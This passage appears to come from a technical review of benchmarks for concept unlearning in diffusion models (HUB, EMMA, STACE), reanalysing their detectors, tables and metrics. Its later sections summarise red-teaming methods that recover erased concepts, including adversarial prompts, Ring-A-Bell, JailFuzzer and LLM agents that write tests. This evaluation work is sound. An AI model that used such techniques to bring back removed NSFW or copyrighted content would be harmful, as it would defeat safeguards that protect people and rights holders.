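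EraseBench's main scores also depend on CLIP, which sometimes gives strange results. CLIP recognised a seal in 53% of the base model's "seal" pictures, but after unlearning, the share rose to 68% with ESD, 67% with MACE and 74% with UCE. The models probably weren't drawing better seals, since recognition of fur seals fell from 95% to between 53% and 58% after the same removals. Perhaps CLIP labelled many of the original seals as a particular species and the vaguer animals drawn after unlearning as just "seal". Similarly, CLIP recognised 37% of the base model's "goat" pictures but 98% of its "Nubian goat" pictures.

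Stable Diffusion 1.4 also takes its text encoder from CLIP, so the classifier may confuse the same related words as the generator. In SEE, the four judges' scores for each method's average target and preserve accuracy differ by only about three percentage points, so those results don't depend on CLIP alone. But all four judges check only whether an object is present, so an image of a distorted tiger could still pass.

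## HUB: one method scored from six perspectives

EraseBench and SEE measure damage around the target in detail, but most of their targets are things that hardly anyone would want removed, such as cats and forks. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) uses targets that people might really object to, and it scores every unlearned model from six perspectives:

- faithfulness (removal and picture quality)
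- alignment with the prompt
- pinpoint-ness (retention of closely related concepts)
- multilingual robustness
- attack robustness
- efficiency

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none did well from all six.

### Thirty-three targets and their prompts

HUB's targets are ten celebrities, ten painters' styles, ten characters such as Mario and Snoopy (which it files under "intellectual property"), and three kinds of NSFW content: nudity, violence and disturbing images. It leaves out ordinary objects such as dogs, which are not the copyrighted or sensitive content that Moon and colleagues present unlearning as a remedy for. Each celebrity, style and character gets its own unlearned model, while a single model unlearns all three kinds of NSFW content.

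HUB has 16,000 prompts per target, including 10,000 ordinary English prompts. The other 6,000 are probably 1,000 in each of five other languages and 1,000 adversarial prompts.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes the English prompts. It first lists 15 attributes that could vary in a picture of the target, such as environment, posture and accessories for Pikachu. The researchers then draw random sets of one to three attributes and ask it for several prompts per set. There are 15 + 105 + 455 = 575 possible sets, so 10,000 prompts would mean about 17 per set if they used every set. One prompt puts Pikachu in a medieval knight's armour. For NSFW prompts, they use a version of Llama modified not to refuse.

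These prompts are far more varied than UnlearnCanvas's single template, but those for celebrities, styles and characters are meant to name the target. *EMMA* therefore lists HUB as testing only explicit prompts. The NSFW prompts, however, can leave the name out. One example for "violent" describes a gunfight between rival gangs without using the word. As in Six-CD, a method's weaker results on NSFW content could therefore come from the content itself or from the missing name.

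The instructions for the style prompts tell Llama to list subjects and motifs instead of painting techniques, but its list for Van Gogh includes "Textures", "Colors" and "Style". One prompt then asks for a Paris street in Van Gogh's thick, heavy impasto, so a model that no longer responds to his name still gets a description of his brushwork.

### Three reference pictures

HUB uses dedicated classifiers where they exist, with GIPHY's detector for celebrities and Q16 for NSFW content. For characters and styles, it uses a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B. The model receives three reference images generated by the original model from a prompt and one image generated by the unlearned model from the same prompt. It checks that at least one reference shows the target, lists the target's identifying features, and compares the new image with those features. It can answer "yes", "no" or "don't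 know". *Mosaic* (2026) uses a similar procedure with a newer vision-language model.

The reference images help the detector recognize Stitch even if it can't already identify the character, but they can also lead to errors. The style category is supposed to test brushwork, but one of its prompts asks for Édouard Manet himself, sitting at an outdoor café. The detector marked Manet's style as still present, partly because the man in the new picture had a beard and a hat like the men in the references.

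Besides the five art styles, Moon and colleagues checked the detector on labelled pictures of five Disney characters. It recognised 83.2% of the characters, about the same share as for styles, and raised false alarms in only 1.5% of the other pictures. If the target really appears in a share $p$ of the pictures, the detector should report

$$p_{\text{reported}} = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p)$$

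where TPR is the share of true cases it recognises and FPR is the false-alarm rate. For characters, this gives $0.015 + 0.817p$.

Four of the seven methods score between 2.6% and 5.0% on characters. With 10,000 pictures per target, chance changes these scores by only about 0.2 percentage points. But the detector's false-alarm rate in the check ranged from 0.2% for Olaf to 4.5% for Winnie-the-Pooh, a wider range than the gap between the four methods. Their order may therefore depend on the detector's mistakes, which more pictures wouldn't correct.

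Moon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a vision-language model is a limitation, but argue that the scores still capture relative differences between methods, even if they may be imperfect in absolute terms. That holds if the detector makes the same mistakes on every method's pictures, which it may not. CA, for example, replaces Mickey Mouse with a generic "animated character", which probably looks more like Mickey than ESD's output does.

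The check was also easier than the real task in one respect, because it used broad movements such as Impressionism and Ukiyo-e, while HUB requires distinguishing Monet, Manet and Renoir. Accuracy also depended on the vision-language model. InternVL2.5 recognised 92% of the Expressionist pictures, while the alternative, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised only 58%.

### What the seven methods removed

The table shows the target proportion in per cent. Lower is better.

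| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.8 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 34.3 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 34.4 |
| SA | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 32.7 |
| SLD | 1.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 60.3 |
| CA | 2.2 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 |

UCE's results are the clearest reason not to rely on an overall score. UCE removes celebrities almost completely, leaving them in 0.1% of pictures, but barely changes the NSFW rate. Its average over the four categories is 25%, though none of the four is close to that figure.

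Celebrities look easiest to unlearn, with every method below 10%. This may be partly due to the detector. GIPHY's classifier has to match a particular face, so a small change to the face can count as removal, whereas a style can still be recognisable after a lot of change.

NSFW content is the hardest to unlearn for every method except SLD, which does slightly worse on characters. Moon and colleagues repeated the NSFW tests with five random seeds, and the target proportions had standard deviations of at most 0.4 percentage points, so chance explains very little of the pattern. However, repeating a test with the same detector can't reveal the detector's errors.

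Q16 is a weak point in HUB. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested image-safety classifiers on about 10,000 human-labelled pictures. On the AI-generated pictures, Q16 had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is best) of 0.84 for shocking content but only 0.61 for violence. HUB uses Q16 to judge nudity, although *UnsafeBench* gives it no score for sexual content because Q16 doesn't cover that category.

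In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), some of HUB's researchers retested four of the methods on nudity, this time using NudeNet. The FID and pinpoint-ness figures match the original ones, so the unlearned models were probably the same and the detector was the main change. The table shows the percentage of pictures flagged for nudity prompts.

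| Method | Q16 (original HUB) | NudeNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.5 | 37.7 |
| Receler | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| ESD | 22.2 | 15.2 |
| MACE | 39.9 | 6.0 |
| UCE | 51.4 | 19.6 |

The relative differences between methods can change with the detector. With Q16, UCE removes nothing and MACE removes less than a quarter. With NudeNet, UCE removes about half and MACE is the best of the four.

Both figures for MACE are hard to trust. *HUB*'s other results suggest that Q16 reacts to something in MACE's pictures besides the requested content. When the NSFW prompts are in other languages, the base model's rate falls by half, to 32.2%, but MACE's stays at 35.4%. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that NudeNet labels collapsed pictures as safe because they contain no human features. Several of HUB's other measures show that MACE's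 NSFW model is badly damaged, so some of the 94% of its pictures that NudeNet counts as clean may be broken.

### Picture quality and general alignment

Under faithfulness, HUB also measures FID on 30,000 COCO captions and scores the aesthetics of pictures from target prompts. The aesthetic scores differ little between methods. The table below gives the usual FID and what HUB calls FID-SD, the distance from the original model's pictures.

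The general alignment test uses the same captions. ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer for a given text, scores how well each picture fits its caption. Higher ImageReward scores are better, while lower scores are better for both kinds of FID.

| Method | FID | FID-SD | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.2 | 0 | 0.172 |
| MACE | 13.3 | 4.6 | −0.345 |
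| CA | 13.6 | 3.2 | 0.127 |
| UCE | 13.8 | 3.4 | 0.193 |
| ESD | 14.2 | 4.5 | −0.082 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 4.9 | 0.006 |
| SLD | 16.2 | 4.5 | 0.077 |
| SA | 26.5 | 21.6 | −0.322 |

MACE changed the model's pictures about as much as ESD did, as measured by FID-SD. Its ordinary FID is almost the same as the original model's because the changes didn't take the pictures further from real photographs on average.

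MACE's low ImageReward comes almost entirely from one model. MACE scores close to zero after removing celebrities, characters or styles, but −1.403 after removing NSFW content. The ImageReward column averages the four categories equally, so the single NSFW model counts as much as ten celebrity models.

Receler's FID is probably better than the table suggests. It lies between 13.3 and 14.5 for eight of the ten characters, but is 26.3 for SpongeBob and 25.5 for Stitch. For those two characters, Receler's FID, FID-SD, ImageReward and PickScore (a second preference model) values are all almost identical to SA's, so the researchers seem to have scored SA's pictures by mistake. Without those two characters, Receler's FID for the category would be 13.9 instead of 16.3.

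### Selective alignment

HUB's selective alignment test checks, object by object, whether a model still draws the rest of a prompt after unlearning a concept in it. For a prompt that asks for a tabletop with a jug, rosemary and a book in Cézanne's style, a vision-language model decides whether each of the four items is in the picture. The picture contained all four after UCE removed Cézanne, but none of them when SA was used instead.

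The score is the share of these objects that the detector finds, so higher is better. NSFW prompts have no score, perhaps because it is unclear what harmless content would be left in a violent scene without the violence.

| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| CA | 58.7 | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| UCE | 57.6 | 55.3 | 60.1 |
| SLD | 57.6 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
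| MACE | 54.4 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| ESD | 53.9 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| SA | 48.2 | 52.5 | 51.6 |
| Receler | 47.0 | 51.4 | 50.6 |

Several unlearned models draw more of the other objects in a prompt than the original model does. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because the original also has to fit the target into the picture, which makes the rest harder to draw. In an extreme case, the original draws only 37% of the other objects in Pikachu prompts, while MACE's model draws 73% after unlearning Pikachu.

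This makes the averages hard to interpret, because a gain caused by the target's absence can hide real damage. ESD's average for characters is only two points below the base model's, but it includes a rise from 37% to 67% for Pikachu and a fall from 54% to 30% for Buzz Lightyear. It might be fairer to compare against the original model's images for the same prompt with the target's name removed.

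### A hundred neighbours per target

Unlike EraseBench and SEE, HUB lets the text encoder choose the related concepts. For each target, it takes the 100 entries in WordNet, a large database of English words, that have the highest CLIP similarity to the target. The unlearned model then draws ten pictures of each, and pinpoint-ness is the average share in which a detector finds the right thing:

$$\text{pinpoint-ness}(c) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w \in N(c)} d(w)$$

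Here $N(c)$ is the set of neighbours of the target $c$, and $d(w)$ is the detection rate for the neighbour $w$. Higher is better.

CLIP has the advantage of picking neighbours that a person would never list. Van Gogh's neighbours include Manet and Renoir, but also Darwin and Woolf. The base model drew a recognisable Darwin in nine of ten pictures. That fell to four after UCE removed Van Gogh, one after ESD did and none after Receler did. The neighbours of NSFW content include "baby" and "doll". The base model drew both correctly every time, but after ESD removed NSFW content, the model never drew either.

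| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 57.8 | 69.8 | 60.9 |
| UCE | 37.1 | 50.3 | 69.6 | 57.1 |
| CA | 42.9 | 55.2 | 67.6 | 45.3 |
| SLD | 37.8 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Receler | 23.0 | 37.1 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| MACE | 24.1 | 38.5 | 46.9 | 13.3 |
| ESD | 20.4 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| SA | 9.9 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 9.7 |

The base model's scores are low because many of the neighbours are hard to draw or recognise, so it is better to compare each method with the base model in the same column. ESD keeps 42% to 57% of the base model's performance after removing a celebrity, character or style, but only 20% after removing NSFW content. ESD's row describes two methods, because Moon and colleagues used ESD-x for the first three categories and ESD-u for NSFW content.

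The methods that remove the target concept most effectively generally keep the fewest neighbouring concepts. Receler has the lowest target proportion in three of the four categories but loses about half of the neighbours. UCE and CA keep most neighbours but remove little in two or more categories. Characters are an exception, since UCE reduces the target proportion to 3.4% there and still keeps 87% of the base model's pinpoint-ness.

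### Pikachu and the banana

Moon and colleagues looked more closely at the removal of Pikachu. The table gives the number of correct pictures out of ten for four of their eight examples, and the average percentage over all 100 neighbours.

| Method | Banana | Lemon | Yellow bird | Minion | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 76.5 |
| UCE | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 75.0 |
| CA | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 73.2 |
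| SLD | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72.0 |
| MACE | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 62.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 57.2 |
| Receler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 52.8 |
| SA | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 29.4 |

In the published examples, ESD, Receler and SA fail to generate a banana, and MACE generates one in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues conclude that MACE removed the colour along with Pikachu, and that unlearning affects anything close to the target in CLIP's embedding space.

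Ten pictures are enough to show that Receler, which produced one banana, does worse than the base model, which produced eight. They are too few to show that UCE does worse with six. The examples also exaggerate the damage, because the researchers picked them by hand. Receler's pictures were correct 10% of the time (8 of 80) for the eight examples, but 53% of the time for the full set of neighbours.

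The explanation fits a finding about text embeddings in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), which compared prompts that name a horse with prompts that contain only words that often go with horses. The two groups lie close together in CLIP's text space, which suggests that the evidence for a concept is spread over many related words. An edit that covers everything near "Pikachu" may therefore also affect "yellow".

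In the follow-up paper, Moon and colleagues also measured the effect of protecting other characters while removing Pikachu. They tested an edit computed from text embeddings and varied the number of protected characters from 0 to 30. With no protected characters, the edit removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged other characters. As the number grew, the other characters recovered, but Pikachu quickly came back. EraseBench's example pictures of the cat showed the same trade-off. CASE, the follow-up paper's new method, reduced this trade-off by computing the edit from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during image generation.

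### Neighbours or siblings?

The concepts CLIP places closest to a target aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Someone who removes Van Gogh will probably care more about Monet than about Darwin. Except for NSFW content, Moon and colleagues therefore replaced pinpoint-ness in the follow-up with retention of the nine other targets in the same category.

The two measures roughly agree on styles for three methods. Relative to the base model, ESD, MACE and Receler keep 64%, 71% and 45% of the other styles, and 55%, 67% and 48% of the CLIP neighbours. The measures disagree sharply for UCE. Its pinpoint-ness for styles is almost the same as the base model's, but the detection rate for other styles in the follow-up falls from 63.6% to 14.0%.

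If that figure is right, pinpoint-ness missed most of the damage UCE does. However, after UCE was used to remove Picasso's style, the detector found that style in 48% of the relevant pictures and the nine other styles in only 5% of theirs. An edit aimed at one painter should not erase other painters' styles more thoroughly than its target, so the figure may reflect an error or a difference in set-up. UnlearnCanvas also found heavy damage from UCE, but much less than this.

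CASE has the best combined score in all four categories of the follow-up. For celebrities, characters and styles, its list of concepts to protect is exactly the nine concepts that the retention score tests, which favours CASE over methods without such a list.

### The same name in another language

To test multilingual robustness, HUB measures the target proportion with prompts in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. A method that has learned to react only to English sentences should do worse on this test.

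The rates are mostly lower than in English, but this is weak evidence about unlearning because the base model also follows these prompts less well. Its rate for styles drops from 63.8% to 43.8%. Celebrities are a better test, since their names don't change in translation and the base model's rate rises from 62.8% to 68.6%.

CA is the only method that clearly fails this test. Its average for celebrities goes from 2.2% in English to 12.8% in the other languages, and two people account for most of the rise:

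| Target (CA) | English | Spanish | French | German | Italian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 2.1 | 43.1 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 45.6 | 48.9 |
| Tom Cruise | 0.5 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
| Ariana Grande | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Someone who tested CA only in English would conclude that it had erased Taylor Swift. Perhaps the training tied the change to English words around the name, but it's unclear why this would affect Taylor Swift and not Ariana Grande. For the eight celebrities other than Swift and Cruise, CA's rate is at most 12.5% in all five languages.

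The five languages are all European and use the Latin alphabet, so HUB doesn't test prompts in languages such as Japanese or Arabic. The detailed results also contain at least one copying error: SLD's ten Italian scores for characters are identical to its ten for styles.

### Attacks and costs

To measure attack robustness, HUB repeats the target-proportion test with 1,000 adversarial prompts per target. A search tunes these prompts against CLIP's text encoder rather than against each unlearned model.

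Efficiency covers computing time, memory and storage on a single A6000 graphics card. The range is enormous:

| Method | Time per model | Peak memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | none | 0 | 0 |
| UCE | about 6 seconds | 7 | 3.28 |
| CA | 15–60 minutes | 12 | 0.12 |
| Receler | 100 minutes | 18 | 0.01 |
| ESD | 106 minutes | 19 | 3.28 |
| MACE | about 2.3 hours | 12 | 4.07 |
| SA | 476 hours | 43 | 6.15 |

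SA trains for 200 epochs, except for its NSFW model, which trained for 500 and took about 569 hours. Covering all of HUB's targets with SA would take about 620 days on one GPU, and the result would still have the worst FID and pinpoint-ness of the seven methods.

SLD's zeros are misleading because the method runs every time the model generates an image, and HUB, as *EMMA* notes, doesn't measure generation time. UCE needs very little compute, scores high on retention, and has the best average rank in HUB's comparison, even though it removes almost no NSFW content.

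### One base model, one target at a time

HUB's prompts, detectors and neighbours would work with other generators, but all its published results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the follow-up gives some reason to doubt that they carry over to other models. On 1.5, an edit computed from text embeddings with no protected concepts removed Pikachu almost completely. When Moon and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on characters in two larger models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, the target proportion stayed close to the original over much of the range of settings. CASE worked better on both. UCE also computes its edit from text embeddings, so its 3.4% for characters may not hold on newer models, although the follow-up didn't test UCE on them.

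Apart from the combined NSFW model, HUB also removes only one target at a time. A company that has to block all ten celebrities in one model would learn little from tests of ten separate models. In the follow-up, Moon and colleagues removed up to 100 styles from one model and measured the gap between the CLIP scores of removed and retained styles. A larger gap is better. The gap shrank from 2.7 points with one style removed to 1.2 with 100 for UCE, and from 8.9 to 3.3 for CASE.

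## EMMA and agent-written tests: describing a concept without naming it

HUB's prompts for celebrities, styles and characters name the target, so a method could pass by removing only the link between the words "Van Gogh" and his style. The model could still produce the style from a description. *EMMA* tests for this with implicit prompts, which describe the target without naming it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where generation is steered away from a concept the model retains, from real removal. They note that a harmless picture isn't proof of either, since a diffusion model also draws something coherent from a prompt of random letters. In one of their tests, they kept the prompt and added extra noise after each denoising step to let generation explore a wider range of images. The share of pictures with the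 target rose from 4% to 22% for UCE and from 4% to 31% for ESD-x, though the higher figures are inflated because they count only the best of several attempts. The same procedure produced the target only 3% of the time in models trained directly to make the target's pictures less likely. But those models were also badly damaged and drew only 52% of unrelated concepts correctly, compared with 75% for UCE.

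### From "cat" to a long description

EMMA has 206 targets in five domains: 79 everyday objects from COCO, 50 celebrities, 40 painters' styles, the seven kinds of NSFW content in I2P, and 30 brand logos, which it files under "copyright". It has no cartoon characters. Five of its 13 metrics measure removal, each with a different type of prompt:

- The name prompt is simply "an image of cat".
- The prefix prompts attach another word to the name without a space, as in "cutecat".
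- The variant prompts use a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten".
- The short descriptions are single sentences. The one for a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail.
- The long descriptions expand the short ones.

ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. Each target has five descriptions of each length and ten variants, except celebrities and styles, which have no variants. The model generates 30 images for every prompt.

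Four native English speakers checked 94 of EMMA's descriptions by trying to pick the right concept from five options. They were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They recognised every logo but only 80% of the styles.

Two more metrics measure retention, one for 10 or 15 randomly chosen concepts and the other for the five concepts most similar to the erased one. The remaining six metrics cover FID, compute use and social bias.

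### What descriptions bring back

The table shows the results for objects, as percentages. The removal score is the share of images in which the classifier does not detect the target, and the retention score is the share in which it detects the prompted concept. Higher is better for both. FMN uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 as its base model, while the other four methods use version 1.4.

| Model | Name | Prefix | Variant | Short | Long | Retention, random | Retention, similar |
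|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (1.4) | 5.7 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| CA | 16.5 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 21.2 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Base model (2.1) | 7.3 | 26.9 | 44.0 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
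| FMN | 5.8 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

MACE's removal score is 98.6% when the prompt names the object but falls to 70.5% with long descriptions, so the object returns in about three out of ten pictures. UCE scores lower than MACE when the object is named, but its score falls less with descriptions, and it is the best of the five methods on both kinds of description. EMMA's text describes ESD and UCE as the best on implicit prompts, but in its table ESD scores well below both UCE and MACE.

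Retention also depends on which concepts the suite tests. MACE keeps 91.6% of random objects but only 79.4% of objects similar to the erased one, and ESD and UCE show the same pattern. After three of the methods removed "apple", prompts for an orange tended to produce orange-coloured pictures without a recognisable orange.

EMMA reports the same pattern for logos, where MACE's retention falls from 36.9% for random logos to 34.7% for similar ones. But the base model's score falls further, from 43.5% to 39.2%, so these results don't show that MACE does extra harm to similar logos.

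For painters, the damage is much larger. The base model draws 67.5% of random other styles recognisably. This falls to 62.4% after MACE, 39.7% after UCE and 31.3% after ESD. UCE therefore keeps about 59% of the base model's performance, which is between HUB's result (almost no damage) and its follow-up's (almost total loss).

The base model's retention score for celebrities may be too low. The model draws 89.7% of celebrities recognisably in the name test but only 78.7% in the random-retention test, although both use names from the same list of 50. In the object, style and logo domains, the two figures agree to within a percentage point. If 78.7% is too low, that would explain why CA, UCE and MACE all seem to make the model better at drawing other celebrities.

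EMMA also reports that unlearned models take two to ten times as long to generate a picture. Most of the slowdown probably comes from the researchers' code. Every method except CA needs about as many calculations per picture as its base model, by EMMA's count. UCE also takes 5 seconds per picture for NSFW content but 20 seconds for logos, although the method is the same.

### When the base model can't draw it either

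The unmodified model can rarely draw a logo from a long description. The logo appears in only 15.8% of its pictures, which gives it a removal score of 84.2%. After UCE, the logo appears in 11.5% of pictures, for a score of 88.5%. By Six-CD's removal formula, UCE therefore removed $1 - 11.5/15.8$, or about 27%, of what the base model produced. When the prompt gives the brand's name, the logo appears in 42.7% of pictures before UCE and 6.4% after it, a removal of 85%. EMMA's raw scores for UCE on these two tests, 88.5% and 93.6%, are much closer together than the removal rates of 27% and 85%.

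The next table applies the same correction to four domains and compares each method with its own base model. The figures are percentages, and higher is better. A negative value means the target became more common. The table omits celebrities because the base model draws the right person from only 7.5% of long descriptions, which leaves little to remove.

| Method | Objects, name | Objects, long | Styles, name | Styles, long | NSFW, name | NSFW, long | Logos, name | Logos, long |
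|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 99 | 62 | 95 | 37 | 65 | 12 | 76 | 34 |
| ESD | 89 | 50 | 97 | 59 | 63 | 26 | 77 | 32 |
| UCE | 82 | 66 | 93 | 45 | 29 | 15 | 85 | 27 |
| CA | 11 | −3 | 80 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 36 | −11 |
| FMN | −2 | −1 | 55 | −15 | 1 | 8 | 43 | 20 |

The correction strengthens EMMA's main conclusion. ESD's raw score for styles barely changes between names (98.3%) and long descriptions (95.5%), but its corrected removal drops from 97% to 59%. EMMA mentions the problem for celebrities and for the weak results of CA and FMN, but it reports no corrected scores.

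The different base model also makes FMN look better than it is. Its raw score for named NSFW content is 66.7%, above UCE's 62.4%. But FMN's base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scores 66.2% before any unlearning, while UCE's base model, version 1.4, scores 47.1%. Relative to these base models, FMN removed about 1% of the content and UCE removed 29%.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Position*, that logos are hard for models to draw from a description. They collected more than 2,000 implicit prompts and tested six models without unlearning. Most of the prompts came from Lexica users, but GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of logos and other symbols. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the right logo only 36% of the time, compared with 82% across all seven kinds of symbol tested, including landmarks and food. DALL-E 3 drew the right logo 61% of the time. Implicit prompts may therefore become a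 harder test of unlearning as base models get better at following descriptions.

A suite can avoid much of the problem by filtering its prompts, as Six-CD does. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a prompt only if the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the concept in all five test images. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) applies a similar check to the varied prompts it uses for the unlearning itself. A filter this strict would probably leave EMMA with very few descriptions of logos.

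As in Six-CD, detector errors still affect the corrected figures. If the logo detector wrongly found the logo in 5% of pictures without it, UCE's true removal for long descriptions would be about 40% instead of 27%.

For objects, EMMA measured how well the classifier's labels matched human labels by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number that either had used. The score was 0.97 for the base model's pictures but averaged 0.68 for three unlearned models. Some of this drop may come from the prompts, since the base model's pictures all came from prompts that named the object. The two alternative classifiers scored even lower on the unlearned models, at 0.51 and 0.37.

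Another difficulty is that a description of a style can tell the model how to reproduce it. EMMA's long description of Van Gogh mentions starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees and impasto brushwork, so a model that had never seen his paintings might still produce something similar. A dog generated from "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" is better evidence that the concept survived unlearning, because the model has to supply the dog itself.

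### Bias after unlearning

EMMA also tests whether unlearning changes how a model draws people. It uses sets of matching prompts, such as "a person", "a woman" and "a man" walking down a street with an umbrella. If the pictures for "a person" look more like those for "a man" than those for "a woman", it counts the difference as bias:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(I_n^{(i)}, I_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}) - f(I_n^{(i)}, I_a^{(i)})\right]$$

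Here $I_n$ is a picture from the neutral prompt, $I_{\text{ref}}$ is one from the reference group (men, or White people) and $I_a$ is one from the other group. The function $f$ measures the similarity of two pictures. A bias score of zero means no bias. The test uses 15 sets of prompts for gender and ten for ethnicity, with ten pictures per prompt. EMMA ran it for 45 of its targets.

The table gives the scores with CLIP as the similarity measure. The ranges show the lowest and highest averages across the five domains.

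| Model | Women | Black people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (1.4) | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| ESD | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.024 to 0.028 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| UCE | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.029 to 0.039 | 0.018 to 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.026 to 0.037 | 0.020 to 0.028 |
| CA | 0.000 to 0.012 | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.028 |
| Base model (2.1) | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.027 to 0.035 | 0.037 to 0.042 |

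EMMA states that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but its table supports this only for gender. ESD's ethnicity scores are equal to or below the base model's in every domain, while CA's are always higher, though sometimes by only 0.001.

Even the gender result depends on the similarity measure. EMMA repeated the test with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures. With SSIM, ESD's gender score stays between 0.046 and 0.052, compared with 0.051 for the base model. SSIM probably reflects a picture's layout more than who is in it, so CLIP seems the better choice here. Still, the disagreement between the two measures makes small differences hard to trust, and the published averages have no error bars.

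FMN is the only method that lowers bias in every domain, but it started from a more biased model, and its scores for Asian people are still higher than those of any method on version 1.4. A low score can also result from damage to the model. If a model drew the same figure for "a man" and "a woman", its gender bias would be exactly zero. Comparing the share of pictures of "a person" that show men before and after unlearning would be a more direct measure.

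### Letting agents write the tests

EMMA's descriptions are fixed, so it can find only the failures they trigger. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (July 2026) presents STACE, a system in which several language-model agents invent new tests for each unlearned model and learn from the results.

One agent searches a library of summarised research papers. A second proposes a test, and a third critiques its novelty, feasibility and detail. After two rounds, a fourth agent writes the code, runs it and repairs it if it crashes. Each test produces ten pictures, which a vision-language model or NudeNet checks for the target. The first agents then use a summary of what happened to design the next test. By default, the system runs ten tests and generates 100 pictures per target.

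The researchers compared STACE with five other tests on ten models, each of which had unlearned one target with ESD. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the target came back. A higher figure means the test found more failures.

| Test | Objects | Styles | Mickey Mouse and Superman | Nudity and violence | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STACE | 77.3 | 51.7 | 18.5 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
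| Ring-A-Bell (automatic prompt search) | 86.0 | 30.0 | 1.5 | 69.0 | 48.9 |
| JailFuzzer (agents that rewrite prompts) | 76.0 | 22.7 | 3.0 | 60.5 | 42.3 |
| Lu and colleagues' fixed tests | 84.0 | 32.0 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
| Synonyms and descriptions | 86.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| Prompts by GPT-5 | 38.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 12.6 |

The paper reports an average of 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell, but the ten Ring-A-Bell scores average 48.9%, so STACE leads by only about two points. STACE also does worse than several simpler tests on objects, nudity and violence.

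STACE's advantage is that it finds failures the other tests miss. Synonyms and descriptions, which are similar to EMMA's implicit prompts, never brought back Mickey Mouse and brought back Superman in 1% of pictures. STACE brought back Mickey Mouse in 20% of pictures and Superman in 17%. It also recovered Van Gogh's style in 90% of pictures, compared with 32% for synonyms and descriptions.

Part of this advantage may come from greater access. STACE's agents can write code that changes the generation process, while most of the other tests only change the prompt. The vision-language model is also given only the finished picture, so its judgment can't show whether Mickey Mouse's features came from the unlearned model or from the test code. Running each successful test on a model that was never trained on the character would help separate the two.

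STACE's language models cost about $0.08 per test, or $0.19 for each test that finds a failure. At that price, ten tests for each of EMMA's 206 targets would cost about $170 per method, plus the cost of generating the pictures.

### Different tests for different models

The researchers also ran STACE on models from five other unlearning methods. Here a test succeeds if at least one of its ten pictures shows the target, so a lower success rate is better for the method. The table gives the percentage of successful tests for four methods and the percentage of tests that ran without an error.

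| Method | Successful tests | Tests that ran |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 68 | 92 |
| UCE | 57 | 100 |
| SalUn | 50 | 94 |
| MACE | 34 | 73 |

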